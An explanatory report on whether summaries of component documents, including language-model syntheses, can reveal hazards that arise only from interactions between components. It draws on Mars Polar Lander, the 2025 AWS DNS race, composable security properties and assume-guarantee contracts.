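# Whether summaries of component documents can reveal hazards that arise only from interactions between components

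## Accidents in which every component works as specified

An interaction hazard is a dangerous state that a system can enter while every one of its components meets its own specification. Because the danger comes from how the components act together, an inspector who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. Organisations also describe large systems in pieces, with a manual for one device, a safety report for another and a test record from a third team, and few people read all of it. A language model can now read all the documents and write one overview, but it is an open question whether that overview can reveal a danger that none of the documents mentions.

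### Components, failures and hazards

A component is any part of a system that people build, describe and check as a unit. It can be a valve, a program, a rule in a smart home, a team of operators or a skill for an AI agent. A component document is a text about one component, such as a specification, a manual, a safety report or an explanation of how the component behaves.

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from the loss it may lead to. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The loss may be an injury, a theft or a destroyed spacecraft. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if both land safely.

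Much of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the whole system. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, however bad the result. Her example is a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

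Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. She thinks it is a serious mistake to treat the two as one property, as engineers often do, because either can exist without the other. A chemical plant may produce its chemicals very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, yet may prevent an accident if the procedure was wrong for the circumstances.

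She derives two kinds of accident from this. In a component failure accident, a component breaks and may cause others to break. In a component interaction accident, there may be no failure, and the fault lies in the design of the system as a whole. An interaction hazard is the hazardous state that leads to a component interaction accident.

Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that a statement about the safety of a valve is meaningless without information about where the valve is used. An engineer can assess the valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on the other parts of the plant, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. If that is right, truthful documents about individual components can support claims about reliability, however many documents there are. Evidence about the plant's safety has to come from comparing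 the documents with each other or from another source.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 to land near the planet's south pole. Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. On 3 December the spacecraft turned for atmospheric entry, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and cut off the signal as planned. Nobody heard from it again. It sent no data during the descent, so a review board had to work out the cause of the loss from designs, code and ground tests. The board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, traces the most likely cause through the software step by step.

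The lander had three legs, which unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic (Hall effect) sensor to signal contact with the ground. The flight software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

The unfolding legs also disturbed the sensors, which produced short false touchdown signals. In tests, these signals lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two touchdown readings in a row as real contact. A false signal therefore always counted as a touchdown if it lasted 20 milliseconds or more, never if it lasted less than 10, and in between only if two readings happened to fall within it. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian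 temperatures. The three legs gave false signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one trial and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the next. According to the board's analysis, both trials would have ended in an early engine shutdown.

When the software received two touchdown readings in a row, it set a stored value for that leg, called Indicator State, to "true". The false signal then ended, but the value stayed "true" because no code reset it. This did no harm for about a minute, because the software could not act on a touchdown until the radar had sensed an altitude of 40 metres.

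At 40 metres the software checked for broken sensors and would ignore any that signalled touchdown at that height. But the legs had long since stopped shaking, so the sensors correctly showed no contact and all of them passed the check. The software now had a stored touchdown signal, a healthy sensor and permission to act, the three conditions for stopping the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22, against a planned 2.4. The programmers of the 2001 lander later fixed the fault with a single line of code that resets the stored value to "false" on every pass.

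John Casani, who chaired the board, described "compelling evidence" for the early shutdown in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000). He stressed that no flight data supported it, so other causes, such as a landing site no craft could have survived, remained possible. He thought it almost certain that at least one leg had produced a false signal that the software accepted. The design flaw is therefore beyond dispute, and it very probably played a role in the loss.

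### What the engineers had written down, and where

The project had written down a rule that should have prevented the loss. In September 1996 it set out the system-level requirements for the touchdown sensors in a change summary. The software had to start sampling the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, but it could not use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. The software also had to test each sensor before use and require two successive readings.

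The programmers worked from a different document, the software requirements specification. According to JPL, whoever transferred the requirements into it left out only the clause about not using the data too early. The software tests checked the requirements in the specification, so none covered the missing clause, and the project also left it out of the list for system testing.

Neither document described the false signals. The altitude rule was meant partly to guard against them, but the people who wrote it had not recorded that reason. The mechanical engineers had evidence of the signals from a leg deployment test on 16 June 1997, but nobody recognised their importance. On 30 June, reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without considering them. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals, was not at the meeting. NASA's *Probable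 Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons learned, calls the signals "known" and adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify immunity to them.

Testing might still have caught the problem. On 4 June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight code running, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a wiring drawing, and the software detected no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring, pushed up on the footpads and got a proper signal, but they did not unfold the legs again. Another test, with a sensor stuck permanently on, went well and gave the engineers some confidence in the code. No one found the flaw until a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go of it, and saw the engine shutdown command come anyway.

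Whether every component worked as specified depends on which document one takes as the specification. Leveson holds that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements demanded. Casani told Congress that the software, which was meant to ignore early touchdown signals, "was not properly implemented". Both accounts can be right, because the software satisfied the software specification but violated the system requirements. This makes the accident a less clear-cut example than textbooks suggest, but more useful for the question in this report.

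A reader with the system requirements, the software specification and the record of the leg test could have noticed that a clause in the requirements was missing from the specification, and that the test had produced a real signal of the sort the clause guarded against. But the reader would still have needed the code, or a conversation with a programmer, to learn that the software kept a false touchdown in memory after the signal had ended. JPL's board suspected that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have considered the matter settled, because the signals would be over by 40 metres. A summary that accurately repeated the altitude rule could have given the same false reassurance.

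### The batch reactor

In the Mars Polar Lander case, someone failed to carry a sentence over from one document to another. An accident at a chemical plant in England, which Leveson takes from the safety writer Trevor Kletz, happened without any such mistake. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm.

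One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. The catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson counts no component failures in this accident, and making the gearbox, the computer or the valve more reliable would not have addressed the cause. Leaving everything as it was when a fault occurred was probably the cautious choice for most of the plant's working day, but it was dangerous during the short period when the reaction had started and the cooling had not caught up. Neither the instruction for faults nor the sequence for adding catalyst would appear to contain an error, so to find the hazard a reader would have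 to read the two together and ask what happens if a fault occurs partway through the sequence.

### How common such accidents are

A cloud service consists of many separate programs, for tasks such as storing data, scheduling work and setting limits, which different teams write and maintain. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), a study presented at the EuroSys computing conference, gives a rough count of "cross-system interaction failures" in cloud computing. In these failures, each system behaves correctly by its own specification when inspected alone, and the cause is a discrepancy between systems.

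One study classified 11 of 55 public incident reports (20 per cent) from the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon as accidents of this kind. These 11 outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. In one Google incident, a deregistered monitor reported zero resource usage for the system that manages user identities. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the identity system's resources, causing an outage that spread to Gmail and YouTube.

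The same study includes a simpler case. Spark, a program for processing data, reads files from HDFS, a storage system. HDFS reports the size of compressed files as −1, but Spark requires the size of a valid file to be zero or more, so a job that reads a compressed file crashes. Each convention is reasonable, and someone who knew both would quickly see the conflict.

The 20 per cent figure is uncertain because the sample is small, the reports are often thin, and the researchers had to use their judgement in sorting them. Cloud companies also tend to publish only their worst incidents, so the figure describes serious public outages and may not apply to everyday faults. The paper's second figure, 37 per cent for open-source systems, appears to come from 39 of 105 issues in an older collection. The compilers of that collection had already labelled those issues as possibly involving several systems,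 so the figure does not estimate the share among all failures. Even so, one in five serious outages is a substantial share, and ordinary testing seems unlikely to reduce it much. Tang and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests exercised Spark together with the other systems it depends on. Their own trial of Spark against Hive, a system for storing tables, exposed 15 new discrepancies.

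They also cite the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, the lander's companion mission, as a classic example, but it is doubtful that it fits Leveson's definition, because an interaction hazard in the strict sense can't be found by checking each component against its own specification. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told Congress that Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. The harm arose between two teams, but checking Lockheed Martin's output against its own specification would have been enough to find the error.

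### Overviews written by language models

People want overviews because systems have become too complex for their readers to understand. Leveson writes that only a few experts understand how some systems operate, and that sometimes even they have incomplete information. A 1999 launch shows how this can happen inside an organisation. A Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage left a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant in the flight software. Leveson recounts in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that several people each handled part of the process that produced such constants, and each fully understood only that part. The investigators could not find anyone responsible for the whole process.

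Splitting a system into smaller parts does not remove the difficulty. *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) observes that in recent cloud designs, each subsystem becomes smaller and simpler while the interactions become more complex and diverse. Each subsystem's document therefore gets easier to read, but the collection as a whole gets harder.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. To get an overview, a user gives it the documents and an instruction, such as a request to summarise the main risks of the system. Each piece of the model's answer depends on the documents, the instruction and the words it has already produced. If the collection is too large to supply at once, the user or other software can divide it, have the model summarise each portion, and then have it summarise the summaries. Another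 common method is to search the collection for passages that look relevant and give the model only those.

The result is a synthesis of many component documents. The model can write a sentence that appears in none of them, and that sentence may be a sound conclusion, a lucky guess or a mistake. The procedure also does not require the model to compare every component with every other. For Mars Polar Lander, a synthesis that only restated its sources might have put the altitude rule and the false signals on the same page and left the reader to connect them. One that drew conclusions might have included a warning that the software could record a touchdown at 1,500 metres and act on it at 40 metres.

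An interaction hazard can be missing from component documents in more than one way, so whether a synthesis can reveal it in principle depends on the information the documents contain together and on what a reader may add from general knowledge. Finding out whether current language models do reveal such hazards requires experiments, with some tests in which the danger is real but no document mentions it, and others in which there is no danger and the correct answer is to report none.

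## What it means that no document mentions a hazard

A hazard that no document mentions may follow from what the documents contain, or it may depend on facts that nobody wrote down. A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the statements are true. Several documents can therefore together entail a hazard that none of them entails alone.

Let D stand for everything in the component documents and K for general knowledge, such as physics, medicine and common sense. S stands for system-level facts, which concern the wiring, placement, timing and use of the components in one particular system. H is the statement that this system can enter a certain hazardous state, and the sign ⊨ means "entails". There are then four cases:

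1. Documents alone: D ⊨ H, although no single document entails H.
2. General knowledge needed: D + K ⊨ H, but D alone does not entail H.
3. System-level facts needed: D + K + S ⊨ H, but D + K does not entail H.
4. Simulation needed: D + K + S ⊨ H, but the only way to derive H is to run the system or to simulate it step by step.

A reader could almost deduce Spark's crash on compressed files from documents alone. Spark's rules on file sizes conflict with those of HDFS, so a reader who has both sets of rules only needs a line in Spark's manual that lists HDFS as a data source.

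Simulation is a way to work out what follows from the premises, while the other three cases concern which premises a reader needs. Finding a hazard can therefore require simulation even when the documents contain every relevant fact. Running the real system can also reveal facts that nobody had recorded, as when an engineer pressed and released the touchdown button on Mars Polar Lander's successor.

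### The open window

A house might have three devices, each with its own manual. The heating warms its room to 24 °C at 17:00 every day, even if nobody is home. In winter, the damp controller opens the windows of its room whenever that room goes above 23 °C, to let out moist air. When the house is empty, the alarm reports any open window except those the damp controller has opened, because otherwise it would go off every time the controller aired the room.

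The family is out on a winter afternoon. At 17:00 the heating starts, and the room it heats passes 23 °C on the way to 24. If the damp controller serves that room, it opens the windows. The alarm detects that the controller opened them and stays silent. The windows are then open in an empty house, although every device has worked as its manual describes.

The hazard depends on the heating and the damp controller serving the same room, which is a fact about the whole system that none of the manuals contains. In another house with the same three devices, the heating is in the living room and the damp controller is in a bedroom that stays at 17 °C, and the windows there remain shut.

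Which case a hazard belongs to depends on the documents as much as on the danger itself. If each manual came with an installation sheet marked "living room", a reader could deduce from the documents alone that the windows would open and the alarm would stay silent. If one sheet read "bathroom" and the other "the room with the shower", the reader would also need a little general knowledge to connect them. If the devices served neighbouring rooms with the door ajar, whether the hazard arose would depend on the heat output, the size of the rooms and the weather, and an engineer would probably have to calculate the temperatures minute by minute.

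### Two drug leaflets

Suppose that drug A, according to its leaflet, blocks a liver enzyme. According to drug B's leaflet, that enzyme breaks down drug B, and too much drug B damages the muscles. Neither leaflet mentions the other drug, but someone who takes both may end up with a harmful amount of drug B in the blood.

The two leaflets do not quite entail this. The reader must also know that a drug builds up if the body breaks it down more slowly while the patient keeps taking it. A pharmacist uses this knowledge without noticing, but many patients do not have it. So although there is a sharp logical distinction between what the documents entail and what requires general knowledge, in practice the boundary depends on what the reader already knows.

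Relying on general knowledge also weakens the conclusion, because most of it has exceptions. The body may have another way to break down drug B, or drug A may block the enzyme only slightly. So drug B *may* build up, which is enough to justify a warning but not a prediction.

Stronger claims need more premises. To conclude that a particular patient is in danger, a doctor needs a system-level fact, the list of medicines the patient takes. To conclude that drug B will exceed the toxic level on the fourth day, someone has to calculate its level day by day from the doses and rates of breakdown. Whether a synthesis could reveal a hazard therefore depends on which statement counts as revealing it.

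### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in Northern Virginia disrupted services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to a race condition, meaning that the outcome depended on the order in which processes running at the same time happened to act.

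DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for DynamoDB's DNS records, specifying which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently in separate zones to apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the previous one. After applying it, the Enactor deleted any plans that were much older.

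Each of these rules looks reasonable when read alone. That night, one Enactor checked its plan and then ran into unusually long delays. While it was delayed, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them and began its clean-up. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, even though it had just come into force. This removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint at 23:48 Pacific time, and the automation could not restore them. Engineers restored the DNS records by 02:25, but failures in other services continued into the afternoon.

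A few days later, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt the fault from AWS's summary and a few assumptions. A model checker is a program that goes through every possible order of steps in several processes and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Younas modelled one Planner and two Enactors, and a model checker called Spin found a violation after storing 23,201 states. In the sequence it found, the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and starts cleaning up old plans, deleting plans 1 and 2. The slow Enactor then applies plan 3, and the fast Enactor resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3.

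Younas admits to having the benefit of hindsight. This matters because someone has to specify what counts as bad before a model checker can look for it. Younas tried two rules, and the simpler one, that no process may delete the active plan, came from rereading AWS's account of the accident.

In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) then asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+, another language for describing such systems. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as a single step that nothing could interrupt, so the race could not happen. The race appeared as soon as Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. This is only one translation, but it shows that a restatement can look faithful and still lose the detail that a hazard depends on.

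To find the hazard, a reader needs to know that another Enactor can act between the check and the write. AWS's summary states this because it was written to explain the outage. AWS's internal documents from before the outage are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did too. A simulation that includes this fact will find the race, but an expert may not need one. According to Demirbas, anyone familiar with concurrent systems can foresee the race, because checking a condition and acting on it later is a classic mistake.

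### Where one component ends

AWS describes the cause as a defect in its DNS management system. This was a component failure if the whole system counts as one component. But if each Enactor counts as a component, the failure was in their interaction, because each followed its rules. Ladkin (1999), who analyses failures in complex systems, makes this point with the Airbus A320's flight control computers. If two of them, ELAC 1 and ELAC 2, each wait for the other's message before sending their own, both will wait forever, although neither has failed. An investigator would record an interaction failure if they listed the computers separately, but a component failure if they treated the pair as one component.

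Ladkin also counts the specification as part of the system. On that view, the batch reactor accident could be a component failure, and the failed component would be the instruction to freeze the controls.

Interaction hazards are real, since the danger to the passengers or the plant is the same however the system is described. But the number of hazards missing from component documents depends partly on how an organisation divides up its paperwork. A company that sold the heating and the damp controller as one product, with one manual, would be more likely to notice what happens when they share a room. The boundaries that matter for a synthesis are those between its source documents.

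### Hazards that only a simulation can show

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but "only by simulation". Simulating a system means applying the rule to its parts repeatedly and observing the result.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns never change, and some move across the grid forever. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five living cells, expands wildly and throws off smaller patterns before settling down after 1,103 steps. The rule and a drawing of the five cells contain all the information that determines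 whether the pattern will grow forever, but according to Bedau, the only way to find out, as far as anyone knows, is to let it run.

Bedau insists that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, only faster, so this has nothing to do with human weakness. Other philosophers have objected that an idea based on what one can derive must concern our knowledge rather than the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer this objection. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system without a computational shortcut is not necessarily unpredictable or emergent.

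This dispute matters little for safety. If a hazard could in principle be derived without simulation, but only through a million lines of proof, a person reading manuals is no more likely to find it than one that requires simulation. Bedau mentions a looser notion that would cover such a case, and it seems the better one here. By the strict definition, the AWS race is not weakly emergent, because a sequence of half a dozen steps is enough to prove that it can happen. Showing that no other sequence leads to trouble is harder, because someone has to go through all of them. For hazards of this kind, reading the documents more carefully helps only if the reader also works through the steps.

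### Properties that depend on arrangement

Some properties of a system really are available from documents about its parts. The weight of the three devices in the house is the sum of the weights in their manuals, wherever they stand. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, sets out four conditions that a property must meet to be a mere aggregate in this way:

- It stays the same if someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
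- It changes only in amount if someone adds or removes parts.
- It stays the same if someone takes the system apart and groups the parts differently.
- The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, at least outside nuclear physics. Volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less space than the salt and the water did separately. Very few properties meet all four, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) also notes, and Wimsatt warns that many only seem to. For example, three amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5 will multiply it by 30 when chained in any order. But this assumes that someone has connected them in a chain, and that each amplifies weak and strong signals by the same factor. Real amplifiers do not, so their order matters.

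The window hazard fails the condition on rearrangement because moving the damp controller from the living room to the cold bedroom removes the hazard without changing any device or manual. If rearranging a system's components could make a claim about the system false without changing the components' documents, those documents cannot establish the claim.

A hazard that arises only from interactions can still be explained. An electronic oscillator consists of ordinary parts, none of which oscillates by itself, and engineers can calculate its frequency from the parts and the circuit diagram. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats emergence as a failure to be an aggregate, and regards it as fully compatible with explaining the whole by its parts, as long as the explanation includes their arrangement. The biologist Richard Levins, whose work Wimsatt builds on, called such systems "composed",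 because one can study each part completely in isolation and still need to know how they fit together.

### Two systems with the same documents

From here it is a short step to an argument that no reader, however intelligent, can find certain hazards in component documents. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if different values of it would produce the same data, so that no analysis of the data can recover it. The identifiability argument applies this idea to documents:

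1. A reader who has only the documents and general knowledge must base any answer on those.
2. Two systems can have identical component documents and differ in their system-level facts.
3. Because of that difference, one system can be hazardous and the other not.
4. The reader therefore has the same grounds for an answer in both cases, and the same yes-or-no answer will be wrong about one of them.

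Answering partly at random, as language models often do, does not improve a reader's accuracy. A reader who answers "hazardous" with probability *p* is right about the dangerous system with probability *p* and about the safe one with probability 1 − *p*, so the average accuracy is one half for any *p*.

The two houses are enough to support the second and third premises. Ladkin gives an even simpler example, which he credits to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Two boxes each output a zero if they receive a zero and otherwise output nothing. If each box's output feeds the other's input, either both keep passing zeros or both output nothing, and their specifications don't determine which. If the two inputs are instead connected to each other, and the two outputs to each other, neither box can ever receive anything, so the system does nothing. The boxes and their specifications are the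 same in both systems. Ladkin concludes that a system consists of its boxes plus the interface between them.

This argument applies only when the documents omit the fact that determines whether the hazard exists. If the collection includes a floor plan or a wiring diagram that shows this fact, the two houses no longer have the same documents, and a careful reader can tell them apart. The argument also does not cover hazards that can be inferred from the documents, with or without general knowledge, so it does not prove that a synthesis can only repeat its sources.

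General knowledge can also make one answer more likely to be right. If the two devices shared a room in nine houses out of ten, a reader who always warned of the hazard would be right nine times out of ten. That might be good enough to act on, but the reader would not have learned whether the devices shared a room in any particular house.

### Conditional warnings

A reader who cannot tell the two houses apart can still warn that if the heating and the damp controller serve the same room, the windows may stand open in an empty house while the alarm stays silent. This warning follows from the manuals (D) and general knowledge (K), although no manual contains it, because whenever D + K + S ⊨ H, D + K also entails "if S, then H". The warning is true of both houses, so the identifiability argument does not apply to it. A synthesis can therefore reveal a hazard that its sources neither mention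 nor entail, as long as it does not say whether the condition holds.

The usefulness of such a warning depends on how easily someone can check its condition. Suppose that 1,000 households own all three devices, and that the heating and the damp controller share a room in 300 of them. An unconditional warning would be false in 700 homes, while no warning would leave 300 homes exposed. The conditional warning is true in every home and takes each household a minute to check. Drug leaflets already use conditional warnings. The manufacturer cannot know what else a patient takes, so the leaflet lists the medicines that would be dangerous in combination with the drug.

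An engineer can sometimes make a condition harmless even when nobody can check whether it will occur. For AWS, the warning would have been that a long enough delay between an Enactor's check and its write could lead another Enactor to delete the active plan. No one could have ruled out such a delay, but Younas removed the race from the model by making the critical steps uninterruptible. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning it on again.

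A general conditional warning, such as "If the devices interact dangerously, there is a danger", is useless because it is true of every house. Specific warnings are more useful, but there are too many possible ones to include them all. A house with 30 devices has 435 pairs of devices and 4,060 groups of three, and it takes three devices to produce the window hazard. The devices in each group might share a room, a power circuit, a radio channel or a time of day. Readers would miss the warning about the windows in a list that covered every combination, so whoever writes the synthesis has to judge which conditions are likely and which losses are serious.

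The writer also has to think of the right condition. In the house where heat drifts through an open door, the heating and the damp controller serve different rooms. An owner who read the warning about a shared room would check, feel reassured, and go out even though the windows were about to open.

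## Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

A safety review of a component usually ends in a verdict on whether it is safe. Suppose the heating, the damp controller and the alarm in the house with the open windows each passed such a review. Someone summarising the three reviews could truthfully write that all three devices are safe, but a reader could not foresee the open windows from that summary.

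No method of combining such verdicts could do better. If the manufacturer had set the damp controller to open the windows above 26 °C instead of 23 °C, it would still have passed its review, but the heating in the same room would never have triggered it. A house with the hazard and a house without it would then have the same three verdicts, so by the identifiability argument the verdicts alone cannot distinguish them. A reader could distinguish them if the summaries kept the temperatures, by comparing the 24 °C that the heating reaches with the temperature at which the windows open.

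### Rules with several conditions

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of the problem for AI agents that use many tools. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. A rule adds a capability to any system that already has certain others. Spera calls such a rule a hyperedge because it can connect more than two points, unlike an ordinary edge in a diagram. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set. To compute it, one applies every rule whose conditions are all present, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears.

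Spera's main illustration is a system that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the customer's request and reading the customer's profile, and the closure grows in five rounds:

1. Understanding the request makes it possible to search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements.
2. The profile and the two searches together make it possible to find the best price.
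3. The price and the visa check together allow the system to book a flight. The price alone is enough for a hotel.
4. The two bookings together produce an itinerary. The flight booking also leads to an insurance quote, and the hotel booking to suggestions for local activities.
5. The flight, the hotel and the insurance together allow a discounted package.

The system ends up with 12 capabilities. If two agents each had one of the starting capabilities, they could do much less separately. The agent that understands requests could search for flights and hotels and check visas, but it could go no further because finding the best price also requires the profile. The agent that reads profiles could do nothing else. If the owner had forbidden flight bookings, each agent would pass a safety check on its own, but together they could book a flight.

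The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. The only rule is {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*. If cl stands for the closure, then:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

The problem arises because the rule requires more than one condition to be met. If every rule had a single condition, anything the combined system reached would trace back to one starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached the same result alone.

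Two rules describe the window hazard in this model. First, the heating and a damp controller in the same room lead to open windows in an empty house. Second, open windows and the alarm's exemption lead to the forbidden state, in which the windows are open and the alarm is silent. No two of the devices reach that state in the model, so checking every pair would not find it either.

The same example shows a weakness in the model. Removing the alarm makes the house safe in the model, even though nobody in a house without an alarm would be warned about the open windows. Adding a capability can only lead to more capabilities, so every subset of a safe set is safe, and the model cannot represent a component that prevents harm. The model also leaves out time. A system that gains a capability keeps it forever, so the model is a poor fit for hazards such as the AWS race.

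### How common and how new this is

Spera looked for rules with several conditions in 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections for testing AI agents. In 42.6 per cent of the records, at least one step depended on several capabilities jointly. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench.

A program inferred the dependencies from ToolBench's records. Two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand and mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement does not measure the program's accuracy, and Spera accepts that the program may have counted too many dependencies or too few. A planned repetition on two further collections had not produced results when the paper appeared. Most joint dependencies are harmless, like the itinerary that requires both bookings. The figure shows that the conditions for Spera's theorem are common in such tasks, but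 not how often they lead to accidents.

Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind for AI agents, but concedes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have known it about if-then rules since the 1970s, and security specialists have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. The paper adds a precise version for systems of AI tools, along with methods for calculating what such a system can reach. The theorem is enough to refute the idea that approving every component separately guarantees a safe system.

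### Two secure systems that leak when connected

One possible way to avoid the problem is to check each component for a stricter property. Computer scientists tried this in the 1980s for military computers that handled both secret and public information. One property they considered, deducibility security, seems as strict as a component could need. It requires that someone who sees only the public inputs and outputs can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

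Daryl McCullough, a computer security researcher, found that securing each component was not enough to secure the whole system. McCullough worked on the problem in two conference papers, *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives a worked example with two systems, A and B.

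Systems A and B are each secure on their own. System A sends and receives secret messages, then sends a public "stop" signal. It then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the messages it received, because A may always have sent one more of its own. System B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it.

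Now someone connects them, so that each receives the other's secret messages and A's "stop" signal goes to B. Suppose they exchange five secret messages before the signal. Both have counted five, so both report "odd". But if A has also received one secret message from outside, it has counted six and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". Anyone who sees the two reports differ can conclude that at least one secret message came from outside. Before the two were connected, the messages A sent hid this, but now B counts them too.

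Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes a device that leaks secrets when someone connects it to itself. The device encrypts secret inputs by adding random digits to them and publishes the result. It also sends a copy of the random digits through a secret output. If someone feeds that output back into one of the device's secret inputs, the random digits cancel out and the other secret input appears in the public output.

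According to Anderson, most problems of this kind arise from feedback, where a component's output makes its way back to its input. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves McCullough's conjecture that a related security property still holds when components are connected, as long as there is no feedback. This result has limited practical use because, as Anderson notes, feedback is everywhere in real systems.

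McCullough's solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness. In a restrictive system, a secret input must not change anything in the system's memory that affects its later public behaviour. B is harmless on its own, but it fails this test because a secret message just before the "stop" signal changes what B reports afterwards. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

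Safety verdicts on individual components can be combined into a verdict on the whole system if they concern a property that the system provably has whenever all its components have it. Ordinary safety reports call a component "safe" without proving that safety is such a property.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers have a more general method for making safety carry over from components to systems. An assume-guarantee contract records what a component needs from its surroundings and what it does in return. Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compare it to a datasheet. Their contracts list four things:

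- the component's inputs
- its outputs
- the assumptions, which limit what the inputs may be
- the guarantees, which describe how the outputs relate to the inputs.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract as a pair (*A*, *G*) of assumptions and guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if *G* holds in every environment that meets *A*.

A system built from safe components is itself safe under two conditions. Each component's assumptions must follow from the guarantees of the components that feed it, or from known facts about the surroundings. The guarantees must also together entail that the system is safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this second condition explicitly for groups of learning agents. Once someone has shown both, separate teams can build the components without consulting one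 another, and the system will be safe as long as every component satisfies its contract.

Rouquette and colleagues give an example with two components, M and M′, in which the output of M, *o*, is the input of M′. M guarantees that *o* lies between −3 and 3, but M′ assumes that it lies between −1 and 0.2. Pacti, a program for calculating with contracts, reports that the guarantee is too weak to satisfy the assumption. The mismatch is visible from the components' documents, even though both components may work perfectly.

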